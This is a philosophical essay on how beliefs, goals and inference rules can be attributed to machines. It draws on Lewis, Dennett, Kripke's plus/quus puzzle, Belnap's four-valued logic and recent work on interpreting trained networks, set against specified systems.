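David Lewis thought that Davidson had given his interpreter too little information and too much interest in language. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including how he moves, what every particle in him is doing, his whole history and what he would do in other circumstances. We must then work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from these facts. Lewis is asking what makes it true that Karl believes one thing and not another, rather than proposing a procedure that anyone could carry out.

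His answer consists of six principles, which he takes from our common-sense theory of persons. The method he prefers applies them in three steps:

1. Attribute beliefs and desires to Karl. They should be the ones he ought to have, given his evidence and training (charity), and they should give him good reasons for moving as he does (rationalisation). His speech gets no special treatment at this stage.
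2. Assign meanings to his sentences. Karl and the people he talks to should come out as generally trying to speak truly (truthfulness), and a finite and fairly simple set of rules should generate the meanings (generativity).
3. Work out how Karl would express his beliefs in his own language. A belief should be the same whether we state it in his words or in ours (the triangle principle).

The sixth principle, manifestation, requires that Karl's beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say. Lewis expects this to follow from the other five.

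Lewis's version of charity is close to Grandy's humanity. Karl, the person being interpreted, may be wrong about many things if his evidence was misleading. But some common inductive method must lead, at least approximately, from our evidence to our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to his. Lewis allows that training may have altered Karl's method a little, for instance by teaching him to beware of hasty generalisation. But a system that had our evidence and drew quite different conclusions from it would directly violate the principle, however sensible those conclusions seemed to the system itself.

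Lewis also thinks that the six principles partly define the word "belief". Something counts as a system of beliefs and desires only if it more or less conforms to the principles. A machine that departed too far from them would therefore have no beliefs, rather than very strange ones.

Two interpretations might satisfy the principles equally well. Lewis accepts that this can happen when none fits perfectly and different compromises are possible, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refuses to accept that two interpretations could both fit perfectly and still differ about what Karl believes. If somebody proved that they could, he says, this would show only that we had not yet found all the constraints. He calls this a credo and gives no argument for it.

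### Asking for less

Daniel Dennett also linked belief to rationality. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as its makers or evolution designed it to. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, attribute to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will act rationally on them. Few people could predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits, but anyone who plays chess can guess that it will save a threatened queen. Dennett held that a system has beliefs if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, and that there is no deeper fact for an interpreter to get wrong.

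The intentional stance works by assuming rationality, so it is of little help when a system goes wrong. Dennett and Stephen Stich argued about a boy selling lemonade for twelve cents, who takes a quarter and hands back eleven cents. He may think that twenty-five minus twelve is eleven, that the drink costs fourteen cents, or that he has just handed over thirteen. Dennett accepted that there may be no fact about which of these the boy believes. If so, there may also be no fact about what Harbour believes when it refuses to send a heavy refrigerated container to Bay 3.

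Christopher Cherniak argued in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) that philosophers had required an impossible degree of rationality. Suppose an ideal reasoner has to check that its beliefs are consistent and uses a truth table, which has a row for every combination of true and false. With 138 independent beliefs, the table has 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. A computer that had been running since the beginning of the universe, checking each row in the time light takes to cross a proton, would still not have finished. Cherniak therefore required only that an agent make some of the sound inferences that would help it get what it wants, and remove some of its inconsistencies. On his account, an agent that made no such inferences would not have beliefs, but no particular inference is required of every agent.

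Cherniak imagined creatures who find long, complicated inferences obvious and struggle with the simplest ones. Ludwig doubts that this is coherent, because the complicated inferences involve concepts such as "if" and "not", and we do not credit somebody with a concept if he cannot recognise the simplest inferences that depend on it. His objection is persuasive if the creatures can never see that modus ponens is valid, but less so if they only see it slowly. Williamson's vixen examples also suggest that a competent speaker can fail to recognise almost any single inference, provided he recognises enough of the others. Ludwig adds that the creatures are not massively inconsistent, so they do not threaten Davidson's claim that beliefs occur only in largely rational patterns. Cherniak's position is therefore closer to Davidson's than it first seems.

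Stich bases a deeper objection on the case of Mrs T in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983). She is an old woman with severe memory loss who still says that President McKinley was assassinated, but cannot say what an assassination is or whether McKinley is dead. Most people hesitate to say that she believes he was assassinated. Stich argues that this is because when we say somebody believes something, we are comparing her with ourselves. We mean that she is in a state like the one that would lead us to say the same words, and Mrs T's state is connected to too little else in her mind to be much like ours.

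On this account, an interpreter must find a system fairly rational only because she must find it fairly similar to herself. Similarity comes in degrees, and observers differ about which similarities matter. The limit on irrational belief would then reflect the range of our vocabulary and nothing very important about a system beyond that limit. Such a system might pursue its own ends perfectly well. Davidson could reply that our only concept of belief is the one we use in making these comparisons. That seems right, but some wider concept might still describe the system better.

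### Three accounts of a cancelled match

A cricket club uses an imaginary program called Fixture to track its matches. The club secretary enters "If it rains, the match is off" and then "It is raining", and Fixture accepts both statements. But when she enters "The match is off", Fixture does not accept it, though it doesn't output that the match is on either.

The secretary can choose from much the same explanations as Harbour's operator. Fixture may mean "usually, if" by "if", it may not believe the rain is falling on the cricket ground, or it may have made an error. All three fit what has happened so far, but they predict different answers to further questions.

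| Further question | "If" means "usually, if" | It lacks the belief that the rain is at the ground | It made an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rained on the ground last week and the match went ahead. Does that contradict the first statement? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rain stops every match, without exception. Is the match off? | Yes | Still declines | Probably yes |
| It is raining on the ground. Is the match off? | Still declines | Yes | Probably yes |
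| You accepted the first two statements. Doesn't the third follow? | No, because there are exceptions | Only if the rain is at the ground | Yes, and it corrects itself |

Psychologists face the same choice when they study people. Ludwig suggests that some participants in the selection task take "if" to work in both directions. If a card cheat said, "If it has this mark on the back, it's an ace," a listener would likewise assume that all the aces have the mark. Other participants may not be paying attention. Ludwig says that they see their mistake when someone explains it, although a few of Wason's own participants did not.

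An interpreter who is determined to keep one description usually can. Suppose Fixture agrees that last week's match contradicts the first statement. Someone who favours the first description can still claim that Fixture uses "contradict" in an unusual way as well. But this claim has consequences for every other sentence that contains "contradict", and the secretary can test those. She has less reason to believe a description the more special meanings it requires.

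In the interesting case, all three descriptions fail. Fixture uses "if" normally when the subject is trains or invoices, and it knows that the ground is wet, but it still refuses to conclude that a match is off and gives no reason. Davidson's interpreter could still say that Fixture believes the first two statements, because its use of the words elsewhere supports that translation. She would have found a local oddity in an otherwise rational system. If Fixture behaved this way on every subject, she would have no grounds for translating its "if" as ours, and without that translation there would be no oddity.

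### Goals and the pursuit of goals

A father who loses at chess to his small daughter may have wanted to win and played badly, or he may have lost on purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this kind of ambiguity is very general.

They describe an agent's behaviour by a policy, π, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. They explain the policy by two things. A reward function, R, gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the agent values it. A planner, p, turns any reward function into a policy, and includes all of the agent's skill and all of its biases. A planner and a reward function fit the agent if p(R) = π. For any policy, the following pairs all fit:

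- The agent has no goals. R is zero everywhere, and the planner produces π whatever the reward function is.
- The agent is perfectly rational. R gives 1 to whatever the agent actually does and 0 to everything else, and the planner always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent is perfectly irrational. R gives −1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, and the planner always chooses the action with the lowest immediate reward.
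- The agent has the opposite of its real goals and pursues them in the opposite way. If p and R are the true planner and reward function, −R also fits, together with a planner that reverses the sign of any reward function before applying p. The two reversals cancel out.

More observation will not help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann next tried preferring simpler pairs, as scientists often do with theories that fit the same data. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Applying a planner to its reward function produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. The first three pairs in the list need only the policy and a few more lines of code, so they are about as simple as any pair can be.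 Reversing the signs also takes only a few lines, so the fourth pair is about as simple as the true one.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true pair takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result, reasonably, to languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. They also conjecture that the pairs people would find sensible are more complex than the silly ones. They argue that a sensible account of a person has to specify how strong each of his biases is. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The result about reversed goals does not depend on this conjecture, and it is enough to cause problems for an assistant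 that tries to infer what its user wants.

People constantly judge what others want and how well they are pursuing it, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone.

### From goals to inference rules

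The theorem concerns goals and planning, and Armstrong and Mindermann do not discuss deduction. But we can construct similar rivals for beliefs and inference rules. Suppose we try to explain all of Fixture's answers by a set of beliefs and a set of rules for drawing conclusions from them. On one rival account, Fixture has no beliefs and a single enormous rule that specifies its reply to every question. On another, it has a separate belief about the answer to every question and only one rule, which is to report that belief. On either account, Fixture never infers one thing from another. Both accounts fit its answers perfectly and are only slightly longer than a description of the answers themselves, so a preference for simplicity does not favour the claim that Fixture reasons.

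Reversal works less well for beliefs than for goals. Any set of rewards is as coherent as its opposite, but beliefs have logical relations to one another. Suppose another program accepts all three statements about the match but really believes the negation of each. It then believes that it is not raining, that the match is not off, and that it is false that if it rains, the match is off. If we read "if" as the material conditional, the last belief is true only if it is raining and the match is not off, which contradicts the first. An interpreter who expects consistency can reject this interpretation, but she is then relying on a deductive norm, because she cannot learn from the program's answers that its beliefs are consistent.

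Consistency does not exclude a subtler reversal. Suppose that each of the program's sentences means the negation of what we thought, and that the program accepts only sentences it believes to be false. Its beliefs are then the same ones we first attributed to it, but we have misunderstood everything it says. Lewis's truthfulness principle rules this out by requiring that speakers generally try to say what is true.

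Lewis could therefore accept the theorem without giving up his credo. Armstrong and Mindermann require only that an interpretation be simple and fit the behaviour, whereas Lewis also requires that Karl value roughly what we value and learn from evidence roughly as we do. These extra requirements exclude most of the absurd rivals, but they do so by assuming that Karl resembles us. That assumption is safest where we already know it is true, and we can't make it when we are trying to find out whether a machine reasons in an alien way.

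### Looking inside

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) proposes to start with what happens inside a system between a question and its answer, which neither Davidson's interpreter nor Armstrong and Mindermann's observer examines. Chalmers belongs to the mechanistic interpretability movement, which tries to explain what a network does by its internal computations. His version of Lewis's problem is to work out a system's propositional attitudes from the computational facts about it, including its algorithm, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and from relevant facts about its environment. Engineers can read almost all the computational facts about a network, whereas nobody has ever had all the physical facts about a person.

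Chalmers wants researchers to build a thought logging system, which would take these facts and produce a running list of the network's attitudes. His sample log for a chess program starts with the goal of winning, then records a judgement, held with a confidence of 0.8, that moving the queen to a certain square will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move itself. A complete log would probably have to include all those trivial consequences, so Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active or important. He would also like to add reason logging, which would record how earlier attitudes led to later ones. For Fixture, this could show whether its computations ever combined the two statements about rain and the match.

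The hard part is deciding what an internal state represents. Chalmers finds two main ideas in philosophical theories of representation. One is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, as some neurons in the visual system fire when an edge is in view. The other is that what a state represents depends on how the system uses it. The two can support each other. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and found that they could read the position of the pieces from its activations. When researchers changed the activations for a black piece on a particular square to represent a white one, the network's moves became more appropriate to a white piece there. The activations therefore carried information about the board, and the network used that information appropriately in choosing its moves.

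Evidence like this can eliminate some of the rival interpretations that behaviour can't rule out. If Fixture has one internal state for "it is raining", and this state affects its answers about matches, umbrellas and drainage, it is not just looking up a stored answer to each question. But such evidence doesn't settle whether a system is seeking something or avoiding it. An engineer might find a number inside a network that the network always acts to increase, but she could call it either the reward or the reward with its sign reversed, and in the second case she would say that the network seeks the lowest reward. To choose between these descriptions, she needs a principle such as the one Chalmers endorses, that a system which wants something will tend to do what it believes will bring it about. He thinks this is probably part of what it means to believe and desire, and he expects it to apply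 even to machines whose psychology is otherwise very unlike ours. This is a normative assumption, but a much weaker one than Davidson's principle of charity.

It would be harder to decide between an error and a strange rule. Engineers might find exactly where Fixture's computation about matches stops short and still disagree about whether this is a fault. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, discusses a mass-produced calculator in which a certain physical state means that a particular number is in register 17. Lewis thinks the state means the same thing even in a defective calculator where it lacks its usual effects, because we should interpret a machine by the scheme that works best for machines of its kind. On this view, something can be an error even if the machine makes it every time. But every copy of Fixture has the same weights and stops at the same point, so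 there is no normal Fixture to compare it with. It would be defective compared with language programs in general, but working as usual compared only with its own copies. Lewis admits that it is sometimes unclear which kind something belongs to, and that its beliefs are to that extent indeterminate.

Chalmers says that nobody has a complete theory of how physical or computational facts determine what a system believes. He also thinks that "belief" and "desire" may prove too crude for machines, and he is willing to replace them with what he calls generalised propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind. Even a thermostat has these, since it represents the current temperature and has a target temperature. This is one way to respond to Stich's challenge, because an engineer can look for such states without asking how much the system resembles her.

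### The whole hog

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think this caution is unnecessary for today's language models. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands the question when someone asks it for the capital of France. They then add assumptions about how mental states depend on one another. One such assumption might be that anyone who understands a question and answers it has a belief about the answer. They conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, with its own beliefs, desires and intentions.

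Cappelen and Dever accuse many sceptics of two fallacies. The first is to argue that because language models predict text, they *only* predict text. Cappelen and Dever reply that a van Gogh is pigment in oil, but nobody concludes that it is only that. The second is to treat poor performance as evidence that there is no mind. Children give irrelevant answers and burst into tears because of imaginary friends, and adults remember things that never happened, yet they all have minds. Cappelen and Dever also imagine aliens with perfect memories who decide that humans are mindless because we can't recall everything that happened 742 days ago. These aliens judge all minds by their own abilities, which is the mistake Stich warned about.

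Their reply to the first fallacy is convincing. The second is not always a fallacy, at least if Davidson and Lewis are even roughly right. A child's odd answers don't count against her having beliefs, since they occur among many sensible ones. If the failures became common and scattered enough, an interpreter would no longer have reason to attribute to her the beliefs they supposedly violate. Lewis similarly argues that mental states in general can fail to play their usual role only in exceptional cases.

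The assumptions that connect mental states can also be used against Cappelen and Dever. If understanding a question requires a large and fairly coherent set of beliefs, someone who observes that ChatGPT understands the question can infer that it has those beliefs, while someone who finds its answers incoherent can infer that it only seemed to understand. The better inference depends on how coherent the model's answers are over thousands of questions, which experimenters can measure. Correctly naming Paris when asked about France is very weak evidence of this coherence, because a stored answer would have produced the same word.

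## How does a trained system differ from one whose rules were written down?

Anyone who wants to know Fixture's rules of inference has to work them out from its answers or internal computations. The designers of a specified system wrote its inference rules, so anyone can read them. Such a system may reason very unlike a person and still be easy to describe, and logicians had built good examples long before today's neural networks. A trained system's inference patterns result from adjusting weights to reduce error or raise reward, and it isn't obvious that anything in this process determines which rules the system follows.

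### A computer with conflicting sources

In "How a Computer Should Think" (1977), the American logician Nuel Belnap proposed a logic for a computer that answers questions by deduction from a database. The data come from several sources, some of which are wrong. For example, one clinic might tell a hospital's computer that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and another might tell it that she is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that contradictions commonly enter databases this way or through data entry mistakes. Engineers cannot count on removing them all, because no algorithm detects every logical falsehood, so the computer has to keep answering questions despite contradictions in its data.

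Belnap gave each claim one of four values:

- True: at least one source has affirmed the claim, and none has denied it.
- False: at least one source has denied it, and none has affirmed it.
- Both: some source has affirmed it, and some source has denied it.
- None: no source has affirmed or denied it.

These values record what the sources have told the computer, which may not match the facts. *On Universally Free First-Order Extensions of Belnap-Dunn's Four-Valued Logic* (2024) therefore describes Belnap's system as an information-based logic, which governs what the computer may conclude from its stored information.

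The value of a longer claim follows from the values of its parts. "Not-A" counts as affirmed if A is denied, and as denied if A is affirmed, so "not" swaps True and False but leaves Both and None unchanged. "A and B" counts as affirmed if both parts are affirmed, and as denied if at least one is denied. "A or B" counts as affirmed if at least one part is affirmed, and as denied if both are denied.

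Some of the results are strange. Suppose the patient's allergy has the value Both and no source has mentioned her kidneys. The computer then gives "She is allergic to penicillin and has kidney disease" the value False, because one clinic has denied the first part and nobody has affirmed the second. A person with the same reports would probably say they didn't know. Even "She has kidney disease or she does not" gets the value None. Still, anyone can work out these values from the rules.

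In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so any conclusion would follow from the two clinics' reports. *Relevance Logic* (MacFarlane, 2016) gives a short proof of this, which medieval logicians already knew. Let A be "The patient is allergic to penicillin" and B be "The hospital is on the moon".

1. A and not-A. (These are the two reports.)
2. A. (This follows from line 1.)
3. Not-A. (This also follows from line 1.)
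4. A or B. (This follows from line 2, since an "or" claim needs only one true part.)
5. B. (This follows from lines 3 and 4, since line 3 rules out A.)

Belnap's rules block the last step. A has the value Both. B has the value False because every source that mentions the hospital's location puts it on Earth. Not-A also has the value Both, so line 3 is affirmed, and line 4 is affirmed because A is. But line 5 is only denied. An argument is valid in Belnap's logic only if its conclusion is affirmed whenever all its premises are, so the step from lines 3 and 4 to line 5 is invalid. Priest's logic blocks the proof at the same step.

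Other ways to stop the proof also have drawbacks. Some logicians have rejected the step from A to "A or B", but MacFarlane asks what could be more relevant to "A or B" than A. Others have accepted every step but denied that the steps together form a valid argument, which would make long proofs hard to trust.

J. Michael Dunn, who developed the logic with Belnap, explained why the last step fails in a 1969 talk, published in Omori and Wansing's *New Essays on Belnap-Dunn Logic* (2019). He recalled that when he taught the proof, he would tell his students that one of A and B is true and that not-A shows it isn't A. Once a student shouted that A *was* the true one and told him to look again at his assumption. Dunn decided that the student was right. He wanted a logic for situations in which people suppose or assert contradictions, but unlike Priest, he did not claim that any sentence really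 is both true and false.

### Tweety the penguin

Belnap's computer does not make some inferences that classical logic allows. Other designers have written rules that allow more inferences than classical logic does. Raymond Reiter published the best-known of these in 1980, in "A Logic for Default Reasoning". One of his default rules might let a program conclude that an animal flies if the program's data imply that the animal is a bird and the program can suppose that it flies without contradiction.

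If the program's only information about Tweety is that he is a bird, it concludes that he flies. If someone then adds that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins do not fly, this conclusion is no longer consistent with the program's information, so the program withdraws it. In classical logic, by contrast, a valid argument stays valid whatever premises we add. Logicians therefore call classical logic monotonic and Reiter's logic non-monotonic.

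Reiter's program doesn't reason deductively about Tweety, but people reason the way it does constantly. Conflicting rules need more care. In a standard example, one default is that Quakers are pacifists and another is that Republicans are not. Richard Nixon was both. Whichever rule the program applies first blocks the other, so it can consistently conclude either that Nixon was a pacifist or that he was not. Reiter's definition permits both sets of conclusions. A designer might have the program pick one at random, or accept only what the two sets have in common.

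Exact rules may still be impossible to carry out. Reiter's program has to check whether a supposition is consistent with its data, and for a rich enough language no algorithm can always do this. A logician can then define exactly what the program should conclude in every case, even though no computer could always work out the answer.

### What a soundness proof establishes

A logician can sometimes prove something about every conclusion that a specified system will draw. A system of rules is sound if its conclusions always follow from its premises, given what the designer takes the symbols to mean. To prove soundness, the logician checks each rule separately. For example, one rule permits the step from "A and B" to A. In Belnap's logic, "A and B" is affirmed only if A is affirmed, so this step never leads from an affirmed premise to an unaffirmed conclusion. If the same is true of every rule,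 it is also true of any chain of steps, however long.

Belnap rejected the rule that infers B from "A or B" and "not-A", which fails this test when A has the value Both. The rule passes in classical logic, where every claim is either true or false and never both. A soundness proof therefore applies to a set of rules under a particular set of meanings, and the designer chooses both the rules and the meanings.

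Sound rules can still lead to false conclusions. If both clinics wrongly report an allergy, the hospital's computer can soundly infer many falsehoods from their reports. A proof about the rules also doesn't show that the program follows them, since the programmer may have mistyped one. Reiter's rule about birds isn't sound in the ordinary sense, because its conclusion may be false when its premises are true. A logician could still prove that a program draws only the conclusions that Reiter's definition permits, and the designer's definition would again be the standard for what counts as an error.

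In *Must Machines Be Logical?*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argues that logical principles may explain how a machine's parts work without making the machine as a whole behave logically. A programmer could easily write a rule for affirming the consequent, for instance, and a computer would execute it as written. Minsky's example of someone who missed this distinction is Edgar Allan Poe, who thought a famous chess-playing machine must be a fraud because it sometimes lost, reasoning that a real machine would be perfectly logical and so would never make mistakes.

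Minsky's distinction also applies to neural networks. Engineers specified every multiplication and addition that Fixture performs, and its processor carries them out almost perfectly, so at that level Fixture is a specified system too. But the engineers' rules are about numbers, not about what follows from "If it rains, the match is off".

### What training supplies instead

Developers train a language model mainly by reducing its loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a text. At each word, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of about 0.22, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3.

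A model's training loss measures only how well the model predicts text. Suppose the training data contain the sentence "If it rained, the street is wet, and the street is wet, so it rained", which commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The model lowers its loss by giving a high probability to the last word, just as it would if the argument were valid. It may still learn to reason well, because texts contain many good arguments and good reasoning often helps to predict them.

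Rewards can come closer to the developers' aims. A grading program might reward the model for every correct answer to a mathematics problem. But if the program checks only the final answer, a lucky guess or a calculation with two errors that cancel out earns the same reward as a proof. Developers can make the program check every written step, but the reward still doesn't specify what computation should produce those steps.

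Some companies also write a document describing how they want a model to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Developers may use such a document to produce training examples or to grade answers. It may include instructions to be honest or to use evidence carefully, and it could in principle include a statement of modus ponens. Even then, the statement would influence the model's later answers only through its effects on the weights or as part of the text the model receives. A computer built to Belnap's design, by contrast, executes the rule its designer wrote.

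### Two programs in one hospital

Suppose the hospital tries two programs, Chart and Consult. Chart follows Belnap's rules. Consult is a neural network trained on old questions about patients and the answers staff gave. On most days, the two programs give equivalent answers.

Chart's designer decided which pattern of bits would stand for Both, so nobody has to discover what that pattern means. No one assigned meanings to Consult's activations. An engineer might find that a certain pattern appears when reports conflict and makes Consult more cautious. On either theory of representation that Chalmers discusses, this would be a reason to say that the pattern represents a conflict. But the engineer could be wrong, because the same pattern might also appear when a report is merely hard to read. The words in Consult's answers are easier to interpret, since the staff read them as ordinary English.

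Now suppose both programs answer "not allergic" when the two clinics disagree. Chart has made a mistake, because its rules require Both. A doctor who complains that Both is a useless answer is criticising the rules, not Chart's application of them. It is harder to say whether Consult has made a mistake. Perhaps the staff always trusted the larger clinic and would have written the same answer. Consult then did well by the standard of its loss, but badly by the doctor's standard if the patient is allergic. The developers may never have considered the case. The training process doesn't determine which standard counts.

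Chart's rules also apply to claims that nobody has entered yet, if those claims are built from simpler ones with "and", "or" and "not", but the rules have limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* describes a case in which several of Belnap's computers report to a server. One reports that a claim is True, and another reports that the same claim is Both. The server cannot record this accurately with only four values, so logicians have proposed sixteen, one for each subset of the original four. Chart's designer can see which cases the old rules don't cover and write new rules for them. With Consult, a good score on a thousand test questions is evidence that it will do well on similar questions, but it may be unclear which questions are similar. A new form for clinic reports might make no difference to Consult's answers, or it might ruin them.

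A programmer corrects Chart by changing a rule and checking the soundness proof again. Consult's developers might instead train it on examples of the right answer. This adjusts many weights at once, so it may also affect answers unrelated to allergies. It may not even correct the original fault, if Consult learns the right answer only for the wording used in the examples. The developers have to test Consult again to find out whether either problem has occurred.

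Real software is rarely as tidy as Chart. A large program may contain millions of lines of code that none of its current engineers fully understands, and they may find its faults by testing it, as Consult's developers do. Still, when they suspect a mistake, they can compare what the program did with what its designers wrote. This comparison assumes that the designers' words have a definite meaning, and the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that it is hard to say what gives words such a meaning.

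### Plus and quus

Kripke presented his problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 plus 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic says that you should have answered 5, because by "plus" you have always meant quus, which works like this:

- If x and y are both less than 57, x quus y is x + y.
- Otherwise, x quus y is 5.

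Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. If you reply that you learned to add by counting two piles of objects together, the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. He agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, but he wants to know what fact about you makes it true that you meant addition.

Kripke's sceptic asks what would count as using "plus" in the same way tomorrow. This differs from the familiar doubt about whether the future will resemble the past, which might lead someone to wonder whether you will go on using the word in the same way.

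Kripke also considered whether a machine could settle the matter by embodying the rule for addition. If the machine is a program on paper, somebody has to interpret its symbols, and the sceptic can offer a strange interpretation. If it is a physical object, it can handle only finitely many numbers and may break down. We have to appeal to what its designer intended to say that it has broken down rather than correctly computed some unusual function. So pointing to Chart doesn't answer the sceptic. But most people assume that designers mean something definite by their words, and if so, Chart has a definite rule. That assumption doesn't give Consult a definite rule, because nobody wrote its weights to express one.

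In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument to training data, which are finite just as a person's past sums are. Infinitely many functions fit the data but differ elsewhere. Testing the network on more examples rules out some of them, but infinitely many always remain. In their experiments, models added almost perfectly when the numbers were no longer than those in their training, but failed abruptly on longer ones. They also examined six remedies from earlier research. Many extended the range, some considerably, but none eliminated the abrupt failure.

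Barman and colleagues argue that a system that had learned the rule would get worse gradually as it reached the limits of its memory or precision. They conclude that the models had learned patterns specific to the training range. The sudden collapse shows that the models could not add long numbers, but it is weaker evidence about how they added short ones. For example, a network may use a separate learned code for each digit's position, and have no usable code for the thirtieth position because no number in its training was that long. It would then fail suddenly even if it added shorter numbers in the ordinary way.

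### What could make it plus?

There are 3,249 ways to add two whole numbers from 0 to 56. Suppose developers train a small network on all of them until it makes no errors. The network can also accept larger numbers, but nobody has tried any. What would make it true that the network has learned plus and not quus?

The training objective doesn't settle whether a network has learned addition or quus, because a network that computed either would have exactly the same loss on the 3,249 examples. Barman and colleagues consider the suggestion that the objective gives the network a disposition that covers new cases too, but reply that the sceptic can ask whether it is a disposition to add or to "quadd". The objective does favour addition over quus if the developers use a calculator program to grade the answers, since the calculator would mark 5 as wrong for 68 plus 57 even if the question never came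 up in training. But this standard comes from the calculator, a specified system, and the network might have learned something else.

Another answer appeals to the function that a part of the network acquired in training. Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but biologists say their function is to pump, because pumping explains why animals with hearts survived. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan used this idea to answer Kripke. On her view, an organism can have an unspoken purpose to follow one rule rather than another, because following that rule explains its ancestors' success. Similarly, training may have strengthened some part of a network because it carried from the units to the tens when adding numbers. If that part later fails to carry, we can call this a malfunction, even if no engineer knew the part existed.

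This account is attractive for mistakes within the training range but less helpful beyond it. The special clause for numbers of 57 or more did nothing to reduce the loss, so it cannot explain why training strengthened any part of the network. But adding those numbers correctly didn't reduce the loss either, so perhaps the function of the part that training strengthened is only to add numbers below 57. The program that learned to move right in its video game raises a similar problem, because moving right and reaching the coin always went together during training.

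Looking at the internal algorithm would help, and researchers have recovered algorithms from some small networks. Suppose an engineer finds that the network adds the units, passes on a carry and then adds the tens, and that nothing in it checks whether a number is 57 or more. She can predict that it will answer 125, and she has good reason to reject quus. But this doesn't defeat Kripke's sceptic, who can still ask why a failure on very long numbers should count as a limitation of an adding machine rather than as part of the function it computes. We can answer that for a pocket calculator by appealing to its designers' intentions, but for the network the engineer has to decide which parts of its behaviour belong to the algorithm and which are defects.

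Simplicity seems to favour plus as well, since the definition of quus has an extra clause. But how simple a function looks depends on the language we use to describe it. In a language with a basic word for quus, plus would need the longer definition. Armstrong and Mindermann faced the same difficulty with planners and rewards, and dealt with it by excluding contrived languages. Excluding them is reasonable here too, but the function that mathematicians find simplest still may not be the one that training finds. The game-playing program, for example, learned to move right, which is simpler than looking for a coin. Kripke also objected that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about what somebody means only if there is already a fact for the hypotheses to be about.

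Theorists of "learning in the limit" study learners that revise their guesses as examples arrive and, in favourable cases, settle permanently on the right rule. Barman and colleagues deny that this answers Kripke, because developers always stop training after finitely many examples, and even a learner that is certain to succeed eventually may not have succeeded by then.

Kripke's own solution was that 125 is correct because a community of speakers would accept it and would correct anyone who said 5. Barman and colleagues object that a speaker belongs to a continuing practice of correction, whereas a model in a test is only checked against a fixed list of answers. The contrast is weaker for models in use, because users complain about errors and developers retrain models in response. Barman and colleagues also make a more important point, that a practice of correction may determine which answers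 are right but doesn't explain what enables a system to produce them.

The internal algorithm is the best guide to what the network will do, but we can best tell which of its answers are wrong by looking at how people correct them. If the algorithm carries digits in the normal way and everyone uses the network to add, we have little reason to deny that it adds. Kripke's sceptic can still object, but his objection would apply equally to saying that a person adds.

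### Learned numbers, designed inference

*Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (Peharz, 2026) describes a kind of system that is partly specified and partly trained. A probabilistic circuit is a network of additions and multiplications that represents the probability of every combination of certain facts. Its developers fit its numbers to data, but they also restrict its structure so that it can answer many kinds of question exactly by following two rules of probability theory.

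When we don't know a relevant fact, we use the sum rule to find the probability of a claim. We add up the probabilities that the claim is true together with each possible alternative for that fact. When we do know a fact, we use the product rule, which implies that the probability of A given B is the probability of A and B together, divided by the probability of B.

Peharz gives the example of Tim, who probably cannot fly, probably can if we learn that he is a bird, and probably cannot if we learn that he is also sick. A small circuit with invented numbers can reproduce this pattern. Suppose it has learned to divide animals into three groups:

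| Group | Share of animals | Birds | Sick | Able to fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | All | None | 90% |
| 2 | 1% | All | All | 10% |
| 3 | 90% | None | 10% | 2% |

The circuit treats the three properties as independent within each group, so it multiplies their probabilities and then adds the results across the groups. The probability that Tim can fly is 0.09 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02, which is 0.1, or 10%. If we learn that Tim is a bird, only the first two groups remain, and the probability rises to 0.082 ÷ 0.1, or 82%. If we also learn that he is sick, only the second group remains, and the probability falls to 10%.

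Like Reiter's program, the circuit changes its conclusion when given more information, but it needs no special rule about birds. Peharz contrasts such circuits with an ordinary neural classifier, which might learn to use an animal's other properties to predict whether it is sick. The classifier could not use some of those properties to predict the others while ignoring sickness, because it was trained only to predict sickness.

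If the circuit's answer about Tim is wrong, its developers can distinguish two kinds of error. The arithmetic may be wrong, which they can check against the rules of probability, or the learned numbers may not match the world, perhaps because the data contained too few sick birds. The designers decided which variable stands for "bird", but the three groups came from the data and may not correspond to any category that people use. The restrictions on structure also mean that some patterns another model could represent compactly would require an enormous circuit.

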